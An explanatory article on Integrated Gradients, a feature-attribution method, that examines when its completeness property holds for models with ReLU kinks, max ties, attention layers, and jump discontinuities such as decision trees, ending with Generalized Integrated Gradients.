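# Does Integrated Gradients work on any model? Non-differentiable models and discrete inputs

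## What Integrated Gradients computes and what it asks of a model

Integrated Gradients (IG) is a method for explaining one output of a machine-learning model in terms of the input that produced it. For example, if an image classifier gives a photograph a high score for the label "fireboat", IG assigns each pixel a positive or negative number for its share of the score. A list of such numbers, one per input feature, is called an *attribution*. IG computes the attribution from the model's gradient, which is the list of its partial derivatives. Each partial derivative is the rate at which the output changes when one feature alone changes a little.

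*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gave IG its standard form. The formula is the Aumann-Shapley rule from economics, which divides the cost of a project among participants with different demands. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2016) had already applied the rule to deep networks.

Tutorials and software documentation often present IG as a method for any differentiable model. Whether this is correct depends on what "differentiable" means and on a condition on the inputs that this description omits.

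### From the gradient to the integral

In a linear model, each feature's contribution is its value multiplied by its coefficient. The gradient is the natural counterpart of those coefficients in a deep network, but multiplying each feature by its partial derivative at the input can be badly misleading. In their 2016 paper, Sundararajan and colleagues took a photograph that an image network labelled "reflex camera" with a score of 0.9938, and found most of the large gradients on pixels to the left of the camera or above it. When they blacked out parts of those regions, the score rose slightly, to 0.9966, so the prediction had not depended on those parts.

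The problem is that a model's score can saturate, or level off, before the input reaches full strength. When the researchers scaled thirty random images from black to normal brightness, the score for the winning label levelled off in every case, and for most of the images it did so at about a fifth of full brightness. A gradient at the input measures the slope only at that point, so it is near zero on a plateau, however steeply the score rose earlier.

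The 2017 paper has a one-variable example that shows the same thing with no network to speak of:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU(z), a standard building block of neural networks, is the larger of z and 0. The function f equals x when x is below 1 and stays at 1 from there on. When x goes from 0 to 2, the output goes from 0 to 1, and x should get all the credit because it is the only variable. But the gradient at x = 2 is 0, so a method that uses only the gradient at that point gives x no credit.

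IG uses the gradient along the whole path from 0 to 2, so it needs a starting point. This is the *baseline*, a reference input that represents the absence of information. Sundararajan and colleagues justify using a baseline on the grounds that when people blame something for an outcome, they compare what happened with what would have happened without it. For images they use a black picture, and for text a vector of zeros. They advise choosing a baseline with a score near zero, so that the attributions divide up the score itself rather than a difference between two scores. A low score is not enough, though, because a picture of a microscope could be altered imperceptibly so that its score for "elephant" was exactly zero, and attributions measured from that picture would partly reflect the altered microscope.

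Write x for the input, x′ for the baseline and F for the model's output. The *path* is the straight line between the two, that is, all the points x′ + α(x − x′) as α runs from 0 to 1. For a black baseline these points are the same photograph at every brightness from nothing to normal. The attribution to feature i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The integral is the average of the partial derivative along the path, where the simpler method used only the derivative at the end point. IG multiplies this average by the factor in front, which is the change in the feature's value from the baseline to the input. A feature with the same value in both therefore gets zero.

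In the example, the path is x = 2α. The derivative of f is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second, so its average is ½. The distance from the baseline to the input is 2, so IG gives x an attribution of 2 × ½ = 1, which is the whole change in the output.

For a real network nobody can work out the integral by hand, and a sum takes its place:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ, with k running from 1 to m

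One picks m equally spaced points on the path, computes the gradient at each, averages the gradients, and multiplies by the distance. With m = 5 in the example, the points are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The derivative is 1 at two of them, so the estimate is 2 × 2/5 = 0.8. With m = 25 it is 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation network. According to the IG tutorial for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, an accurate result can take thousands. Better rules for placing and weighting the points also help. Captum's *Integrated Gradients*, the documentation of an explanation library for the PyTorch framework, lists five rules, with Gauss-Legendre quadrature as the default because it converges fastest.

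Integrated Gradients requires modest compute because one gradient calculation gives the partial derivatives for all the features at once. A photograph with 150,000 pixel values therefore doesn't need more steps than a table with ten columns just because it has more features.

### Completeness and implementation invariance

How does a user know that m is large enough? The answer rests on *completeness*, the property that the attributions add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline:

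Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

Computing the right-hand side takes two runs of the model. If the attributions do not add up to approximately that value, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend using more steps. Captum can return the discrepancy along with the attributions.

Completeness matters most when someone has to account for the model's output. Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, consider banks that forecast their credit losses, rerun the forecast months later with new data, and must explain why the figure changed. The earlier run is the baseline and the later run is the input. If the explanation left part of the difference unassigned, it would not reconcile with the books.

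For a smooth function completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus in a few lines. Let g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the model's output at the point α of the path. Then g(0) = F(x′) and g(1) = F(x). As α grows, every feature moves at once, feature i at the constant rate xᵢ − x′ᵢ, and the chain rule adds up their effects:

g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

When we integrate both sides from 0 to 1, each term of the sum on the right becomes IGᵢ(x). By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the left side becomes g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(x′).

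The proof uses smoothness in two places. The chain rule requires F to be differentiable at the points of the path. The fundamental theorem requires that g can be rebuilt from its slope, which is impossible if g jumps from one value to another, because the slope on either side of the jump contains no trace of it. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues, 2026) accordingly lists completeness among the properties that IG has when F is smooth along the path. The 2017 paper has a weaker condition, which allows ReLU networks.

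Completeness fixes the total attribution but not how it is divided among the features. Take F(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), so the output rises from 0 to 1. Along the straight line from baseline to input, x₁ is the smaller of the two, so IG gives it the full 1 and gives x₂ nothing. The Shapley value, an attribution method from game theory, switches the features from baseline to actual value one at a time and averages the effect of each switch over all possible orders. Here the output rises only when the second feature is switched, so each feature gets ½. Both attributions sum to 1 and so satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that a preference for one over the other seems "somewhat subjective". Integrating gradients along a bent path instead of a straight one also generally changes how the total is divided.

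"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" also emphasizes *implementation invariance*, meaning that two models that compute the same function receive the same attributions. It illustrates this with two small networks, one computing ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and the other ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)). Their inner expressions differ only when x₁ is below 1, where both networks output 0. At the input (3, 1), with baseline (0, 0), each outputs 1. Along the path from baseline to input, the output stays at 0 until the halfway point, after which the partial derivatives are 1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂. IG is therefore 3 × ½ = 1.5 for the first feature and 1 × (−½) = −0.5 for the second, in both networks.

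DeepLift and layer-wise relevance propagation, two older methods that pass the score backwards through a network layer by layer, give the two networks different attributions. Both methods replace derivatives with ratios of finite differences, for which the chain rule does not hold in general, so their results depend on how the layers compute the function. IG depends only on the partial derivatives of the overall function. This seems a clear advantage, since two training runs can arrive at different weights for the same function, and it would be odd for the explanation to change with the weights.

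### The claim "any differentiable model"

The TensorFlow tutorial attributes IG's popularity partly to its "broad applicability to any differentiable model". Sundararajan and colleagues made the narrower claim that the technique is applicable to "a variety of deep networks", and they tried it on two image networks, two text networks and one chemistry network.

Others have claimed more. Captum describes its implementation as usable with any PyTorch model. *No Masks Needed*, a paper on medical-style image segmentation, would be an odd place to look for a definition,

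 but its authors (2025) chose IG for what they call its "model agnostic feature". *Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes*, a 2026 paper, contains the statement that IG works on trained models "without any limitation on the model architecture", on the ground that it is a post-hoc method. That does not follow. "Post-hoc" means only that the explanation comes after training, and a method can come after training and still need gradients.

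The word "differentiable" runs together three requirements, and a model can meet one of them and fail another.

One requirement is access to gradients. Integrated Gradients uses the model's partial derivatives at every step of the path, and these normally come from automatic differentiation, in which software such as PyTorch applies the chain rule operation by operation. The software needs the model's weights and code in a form it can trace. Mei and Lin point out that components of a bank's production system may not expose derivatives. In that case the analyst has no gradients to integrate, even if the underlying function is smooth.

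IG also requires the function to be regular enough that its slope along the path adds up to the change in output. Banks often sort continuous quantities such as loan balances into buckets before the model uses them, and Mei and Lin note that the resulting step functions have a derivative of zero almost everywhere and none at the bucket boundaries. The same is true of decision trees, which are also step functions. Google Cloud's *Introduction to Vertex Explainable AI* defines a differentiable model as one in which every operation has a derivative, lists decoding and rounding as non-differentiable operations, and says that IG does not work for models containing them. Taken literally, this definition is too strict, because ReLU has no derivative at zero. Google still counts neural networks in general as differentiable.

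The 2017 paper borrowed a theorem from economics to argue that methods which integrate gradients along a path are the only ones to satisfy a certain set of axioms, including completeness and implementation invariance. The theorem applies to cost functions, which have continuous derivatives, start at zero and never fall when a participant demands more. A deep network's score, however, can fall when a pixel gets brighter, and its derivative can change abruptly. In *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) showed that the uniqueness claim is false for deep networks as stated, and restored a version of it by adding an axiom. This does not affect the proof of completeness.

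The remaining requirement is that there are points between the baseline and the input where the model's behaviour is meaningful, because IG evaluates the model at those points. Photographs meet this requirement, since a half-bright photograph is still a photograph. For the bank, Mei and Lin give cases where nothing sensible lies in between: one year's loan file contains different loans from the next, an update replaces the model's code, or a committee decides for or against an adjustment. Language models have the same difficulty because they receive words as integer identifiers. No word has the identifier 4,012.5, and word 4,013 is not a slightly increased version of word 4,012.

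If the model has no gradients, the computation cannot start. With a step function, it returns attributions, but these generally don't add up to the change in output, so the completeness check catches the problem. If the points between the baseline and the input are meaningless, the attributions may still pass the check, because it only compares their total with the outputs at the two ends. This third failure is therefore the easiest to overlook.

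The requirement on inputs also has a confusing name. Mei and Lin write that IG requires "vectors of differentiable inputs", and Google Cloud's *Use TensorFlow for explanations* tells users to ensure their inputs are "differentiable with respect to the output". Strictly speaking, only a function can be differentiable, and one differentiates the output with respect to the input. People usually mean that the input varies continuously, so that one can interpolate between two values of it and run the model on the result. Google's remedy, to supply an encoded version of the feature, fits that reading, because the encoding for text is usually the vector of real numbers that the model looks up for each word. But Google prescribes the same remedy for graphs with non-differentiable operations, which are a problem with the function. The Alan Turing Institute's *Integrated Gradients* page likewise lists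 discrete inputs as a consequence of the rule that the model must be differentiable, although a model can be differentiable with respect to every number it receives when some of those numbers stand for categories.

### Why implementation invariance does not make IG model-agnostic

A method is *model-agnostic* if it needs only a model's inputs and outputs, and so applies to every kind of model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, describe this approach as treating the original model as a black box. Their method, LIME, generates variants of the input, runs the model on them, gives more weight to the variants closest to the original, and fits a simple model, such as a sparse linear one, to the results. LIME needs no derivatives, and they used it on random forests, support vector machines, neural networks and nearest-neighbour classifiers.

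Sundararajan and colleagues remark that LIME is "completely agnostic to the implementation of the network" and satisfies implementation invariance. Despite the similar wording, model-agnosticism and implementation invariance are different properties. A method is implementation invariant if it gives the same attributions for any two models that compute the same function. It is model-agnostic if the user needs only the model's inputs and outputs to apply it. A method that uses only inputs and outputs cannot distinguish two models that compute the same function, so, random sampling aside, it must be implementation invariant. An implementation-invariant method need not be model-agnostic, however. IG's attributions depend only on the function, but the ordinary way of computing them goes through the implementation one operation at a time.

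The one-ReLU example shows the benefit of this requirement. Sundararajan and colleagues object that LIME may sample only the flat part of a function. If all its variants of x = 2 lie above 1, the model returns 1 for all of them, so the fitted line is flat and x gets no credit. IG gives x credit because its path starts at the baseline and has to cross the sloped part of the function.

Suppose a researcher has one copy of a smooth network on their own machine and can reach another copy only through a web interface that returns scores. IG attributions are the same for both copies, as implementation invariance requires, but the researcher can use automatic differentiation to get the gradients only on the local copy. LIME can explain either copy because it needs only the model's outputs.

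## Networks with kinks, such as ReLU and max

The chain-rule proof of completeness assumes a smooth function, but most neural networks are not smooth. ReLU has a *kink* at zero, where it is continuous but has no derivative, because its slope is 0 on the left and 1 on the right. The maximum of two numbers has a kink wherever they are equal. Image networks often contain both, since a max-pooling layer keeps only the largest value in each small patch of its input. A network with thousands of ReLUs has kinks all over its input space, and the straight path from a baseline to an input usually crosses many of them.

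Crossing a kink does not by itself make the attributions wrong. In the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the path from 0 to 2 crosses the kink halfway, at x = 1. A single point has no width, so it adds nothing to the integral, and x still gets the full credit of 1.

### The original condition and Cantor's staircase

Sundararajan and colleagues state completeness for any function that is "differentiable almost everywhere", meaning everywhere except on a set of measure zero. A set on a line has measure zero if intervals of arbitrarily small total length can cover it. In a footnote, they specify that F must be continuous everywhere and that the points where its partial derivatives are discontinuous must form a set of measure zero. They add that networks built from sigmoids, ReLUs and pooling operators meet this condition.

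In *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, Lerma and Lucas (2021) object that this condition is too weak for the proposition to be true. Their counterexample is Cantor's staircase, a continuous function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1. The function equals ½ on the middle third of the interval. Of the two pieces that remain, it equals ¼ on the middle third of the left piece and ¾ on the middle third of the right piece. The construction continues in the same way on the four remaining pieces, and so on forever. The flat parts have a total length of 1/3 + 2/9 + 4/27 + … = 1, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. Yet the function never jumps, because the difference in height between neighbouring flat parts shrinks towards zero as the construction continues.

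With baseline 0 and input 1, IG integrates a derivative of zero and gives x an attribution of 0. This violates completeness, which requires an attribution of 1 because the output rises by 1.

Cantor's staircase shows that the proposition lacks a limit on the function's slope, though nobody trains a network to compute this function. After n rounds of the construction, the function rises only on 2ⁿ pieces, each 3⁻ⁿ long, and it rises by 2⁻ⁿ on each. The average slope on these pieces is (3/2)ⁿ, which is about 58 after ten rounds and about 3,300 after twenty. Their total length shrinks to 0.0003 after twenty rounds. A function whose slope has no upper limit can do all its rising on a set of measure zero, which contributes nothing to an integral.

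Lerma and Lucas also object that "almost everywhere" in the footnote refers to the whole input space, whereas IG uses only the points on one line, a difference that matters for real networks. A line has no area, so a function of two variables can be differentiable almost everywhere in the plane but nowhere on a particular line. For example, max(x, y) has no partial derivatives at any point where x = y.

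### A limit on the slope

Lerma and Lucas repair the proposition with two premises. One is that F is *Lipschitz continuous*, which means that there is a constant K such that

|F(x) − F(y)| ≤ K × ‖x − y‖

for all points x and y in some open region that contains the path. In other words, the output never changes by more than K times the distance moved. The other premise is that F is differentiable at almost every point of the path itself.

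The proof again uses g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)), the model's output at point α on the path. If α increases by some amount, the input moves by ‖x − x′‖ times that amount, so g changes by at most K‖x − x′‖ times that amount. The slope of g is therefore bounded too.

Now take any set of measure zero between 0 and 1 and cover it with intervals of total length δ. Over those intervals g can change by at most K‖x − x′‖δ, and since δ can be as small as one likes, g cannot hide any of its change in such a set as Cantor's staircase does. Mathematicians call this property absolute continuity. For functions that have it, the fundamental theorem of calculus holds even if the derivative is missing on a set of measure zero:

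g(1) − g(0) = ∫₀¹ g′(α) dα

Under the premise about the path, F is differentiable at almost every α, so the chain rule gives g′(α) as the usual sum over features. Integrating each feature's term over α gives its attribution.

The premise about the path is needed even for Lipschitz functions. Rademacher's theorem guarantees that a Lipschitz function is differentiable almost everywhere in its region, but the function can still fail to be differentiable along an entire line within that region. For example, max(x, y) is Lipschitz but has no partial derivatives on the line x = y.

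A bounded slope is sufficient for completeness but not necessary. The slope of √x grows without bound as x approaches 0, but it still integrates to 1 between 0 and 1.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) credits Lerma and Lucas with the result but gives it in a stricter form. It counts a method as complete only if the method's attributions add up for every model in a class, every baseline and every input. It therefore requires that the models either all be continuously differentiable everywhere, or all be Lipschitz on an open input space and, for every pair of inputs, differentiable at almost every point of the segment between them.

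ReLU networks with two or more inputs generally meet neither condition. For example, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) has a kink all along the line x₁ + x₂ = 0, so the pair (0, 0) and (1, −1) violates the requirement on segments. Explaining one prediction requires much less, because Lerma and Lucas's premises concern only the path from one baseline to one input.

### Attention layers

Networks with kinks normally satisfy the limit on the slope. *Piecewise smooth functions and conservative fields* (Traoré, 2026) restates two known facts, that continuous functions made of finitely many smooth pieces are Lipschitz near every point and that composing two such functions gives another. Networks that combine ReLU and max with smooth layers are functions of this kind. The constant K may differ from place to place, but finitely many of these local constants cover a path of finite length, so the largest of them works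 for the whole path.

Attention layers, which let a language model's representation of one word draw on those of other words, look like an exception because they multiply their inputs by one another. Take the simplest case, in which a single number represents each of two words, x₁ and x₂, and every learned weight is 1. The layer's output for the first word is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The weights w₁ and w₂ come from applying softmax, which turns scores into positive numbers that sum to 1, to the scores x₁x₁ and x₁x₂. When one differentiates the output with respect to x₁ at x₁ = 0, the slope is

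½ + x₂²/4

At x₂ = 10 this is 25.5, and at x₂ = 100 it is 2,500.5. No single K works for all inputs, so even this tiny attention layer is not Lipschitz on its whole input space. But on the path between one baseline and one input, x₂ and the slope both stay within finite ranges, which is enough for the proof.

Ordinary attention doesn't add kinks either, since it consists of sums, products, exponentials and division by a positive number. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, study networks composed of finitely many ReLUs and real-analytic layers, meaning layers that a power series describes near every point. Their examples include softmax but not attention, though attention fits their formal definition.

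The limit on the slope can still be large. Language models usually contain normalization layers that divide a vector by √(variance + ε), where ε is a small constant such as 0.00001. If the baseline is a vector of zeros, its variance is 0 and the slope near the baseline is about 1/√ε, or 316. Completeness still holds, but much of the output's change may happen very near the baseline, where a sum with few steps can miss it.

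### When the whole path lies on a kink

Real networks can violate the premise about the path. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use the function F(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). Every point on the path has the form (α, α), so the two features are always equal. At any of these points, a small increase in x₁ raises the maximum by the same amount, while a small decrease leaves it unchanged. The slope is 1 on one side and 0 on the other, so the partial derivative with respect to x₁ does not exist, and the same is true for x₂. They conclude that IG is undefined in this case.

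The output along the path is smooth, since g(α) = α. The total attribution is 1, and only a rule for dividing it between the two features is missing.

Software still returns an answer. The following calculation comes from none of these papers, but it is short enough to check by hand. PyTorch and TensorFlow both set the derivative of ReLU at zero to 0. A programmer can write the maximum as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂, an identity that Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also use, or as ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁. The argument of ReLU is zero everywhere on the path, so automatic differentiation returns only the derivative of the second term. The last row of the table replaces ReLU with softplus, a smooth function with almost the same shape and a slope of ½ at zero.

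| How the code computes the maximum | Gradient at every point of the path | Attribution to x₁ | Attribution to x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂ | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁ | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Either formula with softplus for ReLU | (½, ½) | ½ | ½ |

The attributions sum to 1 in every row, so every row passes the completeness check. But the first two rows give opposite explanations of the same function, so implementation invariance fails in practice, and the user gets no warning. This does not refute the theorem that IG is implementation invariant, because IG is undefined here.

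The first two rows also break an axiom that Sundararajan and colleagues call symmetry preservation. It requires two features to get equal attributions if swapping them never changes the output and they have equal values in the baseline and equal values in the input. Lerma and Lucas proved that IG with a straight path satisfies this axiom, but only for functions that meet their two premises.

### Replacing ReLU with softplus

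Since softplus gives the even split, it is tempting to define IG for a network with kinks as the limit of IG for smooth approximations. Softplus has a parameter β that controls its sharpness:

s_β(z) = ln(1 + e^(βz)) / β

The slope of softplus rises gradually from 0 to 1 as z goes from negative to positive. Softplus differs most from ReLU at z = 0, where the gap is ln(2)/β, so the gap shrinks to zero as β grows.

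Lundstrom and Razaviyayn approximate a network F by replacing every ReLU with s_β. They prove that almost every point of the input space has a neighbourhood in which F coincides with a real-analytic function, and that at those points the gradient of the approximation converges to the gradient of F. The IG attributions for the approximation therefore converge to those for F if almost every point of the path is one of these points.

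A path near the tie illustrates the theorem. For the maximum with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0.9), the first feature is larger everywhere on the path except the baseline, so IG gives it an attribution of 1. With the softplus version, its attribution is 0.62 for β = 10, 0.93 for β = 100 and 0.99 for β = 1,000. If the input is (1, 1) instead, the softplus version gives the first feature ½ for every β. The theorem's condition on the path excludes this input because no point on the path is well-behaved, so the theorem does not establish ½ as the correct attribution.

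The value ½ depends on which formula we use for the maximum. ReLU never returns a negative number, so applying it twice gives the same result as applying it once, and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − x₂)) + x₂ also computes the maximum. If we replace both ReLUs with softplus, the inner function has a slope of ½ at zero and returns ln(2)/β, where the outer function has a slope of 2/3. The product of the slopes is 1/3, so the attributions are 1/3 for x₁ and 2/3 for x₂, whatever the value of β. Smoothing produces a gradient at every point, but when the path runs along a kink, the attributions still depend on how the code computes the function.

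### What automatic differentiation adds up to

In the table, the software used "gradients" at points where no gradient exists, and the attributions still had the right total. This was not luck, although the outputs of automatic differentiation at a kink can be plainly wrong. Lewis and Tian (2021), in *The structure of conservative gradient fields*, give the formula

f(s) = ReLU(−s) + s − ReLU(s)

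which equals 0 for every s, so its derivative is 0 everywhere. An implementation of automatic differentiation in TensorFlow returns 0 for every s except s = 0, where it returns 1. With the convention that ReLU has derivative 0 at zero, only the s in the middle contributes.

Bolte and Pauwels (2020), in *Conservative set valued fields, automatic differentiation, stochastic gradient methods and deep learning*, introduced a concept that explains why such errors need not spoil the sum. A *conservative field* assigns to each input a set of vectors, any of which may stand in for the gradient. Let γ(t) be a curve through the input space with velocity γ′(t). At almost every moment t, each vector v in the set at γ(t) must give the correct rate of change of the output:

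d/dt F(γ(t)) = v · γ′(t)

The dot means multiplying the matching entries of the two vectors and adding the products. The equation must hold for every absolutely continuous curve, including straight paths. Bolte and Pauwels prove that the set contains only the ordinary gradient at almost every input. They also report that automatic differentiation yields conservative fields for a wide class of functions with kinks.

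For the maximum, the set at a tie can contain (1, 0), (0, 1) and every point in between. The path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) has velocity (1, 1), so every vector (v₁, v₂) in the set gives the same rate, 1 × v₁ + 1 × v₂ = 1. On a path that crosses the tie at an angle, the vectors would give different rates, but only at the instant of crossing.

Traoré gives a more concrete version of the result that fits networks well. Each ReLU is on when its argument is positive and off otherwise. Once we fix which ReLUs are on, the network computes one smooth formula, and automatic differentiation returns the gradient of that formula. Traoré calls a gradient chosen this way a piecewise gradient and proves that it satisfies the equation above along every Lipschitz curve and belongs to a conservative field.

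The proof uses the fact that a function that is zero on a set has a derivative of zero at almost every point of that set. If two of the smooth formulas agree on part of the path, their difference is zero there, so they change at the same rate along the path at almost every point of that part. The total is therefore the same whichever formula the software differentiates. For the maximum, the two formulas are x₁ and x₂, and both rise at rate 1 along the diagonal.

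The earlier theory already covered ReLU networks, as Traoré acknowledges. The new theorem extends that theory to functions whose pieces fit together too irregularly for the older methods.

IG therefore satisfies completeness for every baseline and input when one integrates the outputs of automatic differentiation, even if the whole path lies on a kink. This covers the cases that the conditions in Bilodeau and colleagues leave open for ReLU networks. Completeness holds exactly only for the integral. If s goes from −1 to 1 in Lewis and Tian's formula and one of 100 equally spaced steps lands on s = 0, the sum is 2 × 1/100 = 0.02 instead of 0, and the error shrinks as the number of steps grows.

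Attributions can still be wrong when their total is correct. If s = x₁ − x₂ in Lewis and Tian's formula, then s is zero along the whole path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and the software returns the gradient (1, −1) at every step. The attributions are therefore 1 and −1, although the model always outputs 0. They sum to 0, as completeness requires, but they violate another axiom of the 2017 paper, that a feature on which the function does not depend gets an attribution of zero. Adding this expression, multiplied by 1,000, to any network would change no predictions, apart from rounding. But for inputs with x₁ = x₂ = 1 and a baseline of zeros, it would shift the attributions to these two features by 1,000 in opposite directions.

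Lewis and Tian's main theorem describes the form these errors can take. It applies to functions defined by finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities, which include ReLU networks. If a conservative field for such a function can be defined in the same way, each vector in it is the sum of two parts. One is a limit of gradients at nearby points, or a weighted average of such limits. The other is perpendicular to one of finitely many smooth surfaces that divide up the input space. When a path runs inside one of these surfaces, the perpendicular part doesn't affect the total, but it can move unlimited credit from one feature to another.

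### How often it happens

None of these papers measures how often a real path runs along a kink, so we have to reason from the geometry. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that the kinks of a network with ReLU and max form a set of measure zero, but this alone does not rule out a path that stays inside the set.

In a network made only of linear layers and ReLUs, the kinks lie on finitely many flat surfaces. The straight path from the baseline to the input can run along one of these surfaces only if the surface, extended in all directions, contains both points. For a given baseline, the inputs that meet this condition also lie on finitely many flat surfaces. An input with even a little continuous random noise has zero probability of landing on one of them.

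Real inputs are not random in this way, but a ReLU with learned weights is still unlikely to cause trouble. Suppose its argument is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b and the baseline is all zeros. The argument is zero along the whole path only if b = 0 and w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = 0 exactly, which training seldom produces. A network without the constants b can meet this condition in the black areas of a photograph, where every pixel is 0. But those pixels have the same value in the baseline, so their IG attributions are zero anyway.

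Max pooling, however, compares values that the same weights produce at different positions. In an overexposed sky, every pixel has the value 255. With a black baseline, these pixels stay equal along the whole path, so the layer before the pooling computes equal values at neighbouring positions, whatever its weights are. If these values are positive and the pooling layer takes their maximum, the path lies on a kink from start to finish. Ties between ReLUs that are all off are harmless, because a small change in any of their inputs does not change the output.

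I therefore expect exact ties to be common in photographs with uniform areas, but to do little damage there. Pooling layers usually pass the gradient to one of the tied positions, so the credit may land a few pixels away from where it otherwise would, which hardly shows on a heat map. Ties could do more harm in a table of yes-or-no columns. If a lending model takes the maximum of "missed a payment" and "overdrew the account", and both are true of an applicant, the order of the two terms in the code could decide which one gets all the credit. A user can test for this by moving the baseline slightly. In the maximum example, x₁ gets all the credit with baseline (0.001, 0), and x₂ gets all of it with (0, 0.001). Networks that use only smooth activation functions, as many recent language models do, have no kinks and so cannot have this problem.

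Near-ties are a more common difficulty, even though IG has a definite value there. For the maximum with baseline (0, 0), IG attributes the whole output to x₁ at the input (1, 0.99) and to x₂ at (0.99, 1). Lundstrom and colleagues prove that IG can fail to be Lipschitz in the input when a network contains ReLU or max, so a tiny change to the input can alter the attributions drastically. They also show that if the gradient is Lipschitz with constant L, the attribution to a feature changes by at most (M + rL/2) times the distance the input moves, where M is the largest size of that feature's partial derivative and r is the width of the feature's range. The maximum has no such L, because its gradient jumps from (1, 0) to (0, 1) at the tie.

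## Models with jumps, such as decision trees and hard routing

*Explainable Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2024) notes that completeness still holds for a model with kinks if the model is continuous and piecewise differentiable. A decision tree is differentiable inside each region, but it is not continuous, because its output jumps from one region to the next.

For example, a tree with two features might output 0 if x₁ is at most 0.5. Otherwise it outputs 2 if x₂ is at most 0.8, and 5 if x₂ is larger. With baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the path consists of the points (α, α) for α from 0 to 1. The output is 0 up to α = 0.5, then 2 up to α = 0.8, and 5 after that. Between jumps, a small change to either feature doesn't change the output, so both partial derivatives are zero. One partial derivative is undefined at each jump, but two isolated points don't affect the integral. IG therefore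 attributes 0 to both features, although the output rises by 5 between the baseline and the input.

The same happens with random forests and boosted trees, which average or add up many trees, because a sum of flat pieces is flat. Using more integration steps does not change this.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, prove a formula for the shortfall. If g(α), the output along the path, is smooth except for jumps at finitely many interior points τ₁, …, τ_J, then

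g(1) − g(0) = ∫₀¹ g′(α) dα + Σⱼ [g(τⱼ⁺) − g(τⱼ⁻)]

where g(τ⁺) and g(τ⁻) are the values just after and just before the jump. IG's attributions add up to the integral only, so they fall short by the sum of the jumps. In the tree the integral is 0 and the jumps are 2 and 3.

The completeness check usually detects this, but it can miss jumps that cancel out. Suppose the tree's last two outputs are 5 and 0 instead of 2 and 5. The output then rises by 5 when x₁ passes 0.5 and falls by 5 when x₂ passes 0.8. Both ends of the path have output 0, so IG's attributions of (0, 0) pass the check even though each feature changed the output along the way.

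### Generalized Integrated Gradients

*Generalized Integrated Gradients* (Merrill, Ward and colleagues, 2019) extends IG to models with jumps. Lenders in the United States have to explain their model-based decisions. A credit score may combine boosted trees with a neural network and then convert the result into a rank among applicants, and IG cannot explain such a combination. All five authors worked for ZestFinance, which makes software for lenders, and they cite two of their own patent applications on the subject. The title page has the placeholder "Editor: TBD", and nothing in the paper indicates peer review.

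Generalized Integrated Gradients (GIG) keeps the straight path. It finds every point at which the path crosses a split, measures the jump there, and credits it to the feature that crossed. Between the jumps it integrates the gradient as usual. The attribution is the sum of the two parts:

GIGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ dα + (sum of the jumps at which feature i crosses a split)

In the tree, x₁ crosses its split at α = 0.5 and gets an attribution of 2, and x₂ crosses at α = 0.8 and gets 3. The tree's output is constant between splits, so the integral is zero and the attributions are (2, 3), which add up to 5.

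Both parts matter in a model that outputs x₁ when x₂ is at most 0.5, and 3x₁ otherwise. On the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the derivative with respect to x₁ is 1 for the first half and 3 for the second, averaging 2. The output also jumps from 0.5 to 1.5 at the halfway point, where x₂ crosses 0.5. GIG credits this jump to x₂ and gives (2, 1), which adds up to the full change of 3. IG leaves out the jump and gives (2, 0).

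To justify giving the whole jump to the feature that crossed the threshold, Merrill and colleagues imagine replacing the jump at x₁ = 0.5 with ever steeper ramps that depend on x₁ alone. Each ramp's gradient points along the x₁ axis, so IG gives x₁ the ramp's full height, regardless of how steep the ramp is or which direction the path comes from.

Ward, Kamkar and Budzik (2020), in *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms*, give an efficient way to find the crossings. Their algorithm starts at the top of the tree with the whole path and compares the first split with the two ends. If both ends lie on the same side, it follows that branch and ignores the other. If they lie on different sides, it cuts the path at the crossing and sends each part down its own branch. In the example it cuts at 0.5, reaches the leaf with output 0, cuts the remainder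 at 0.8, and reaches the leaves with outputs 2 and 5. For a forest, it merges the lists of crossings from all the trees. (The printed pseudocode sends both parts of a cut path down the same branch, so anyone who copies it must correct the second call.)

### Crossing several splits at once

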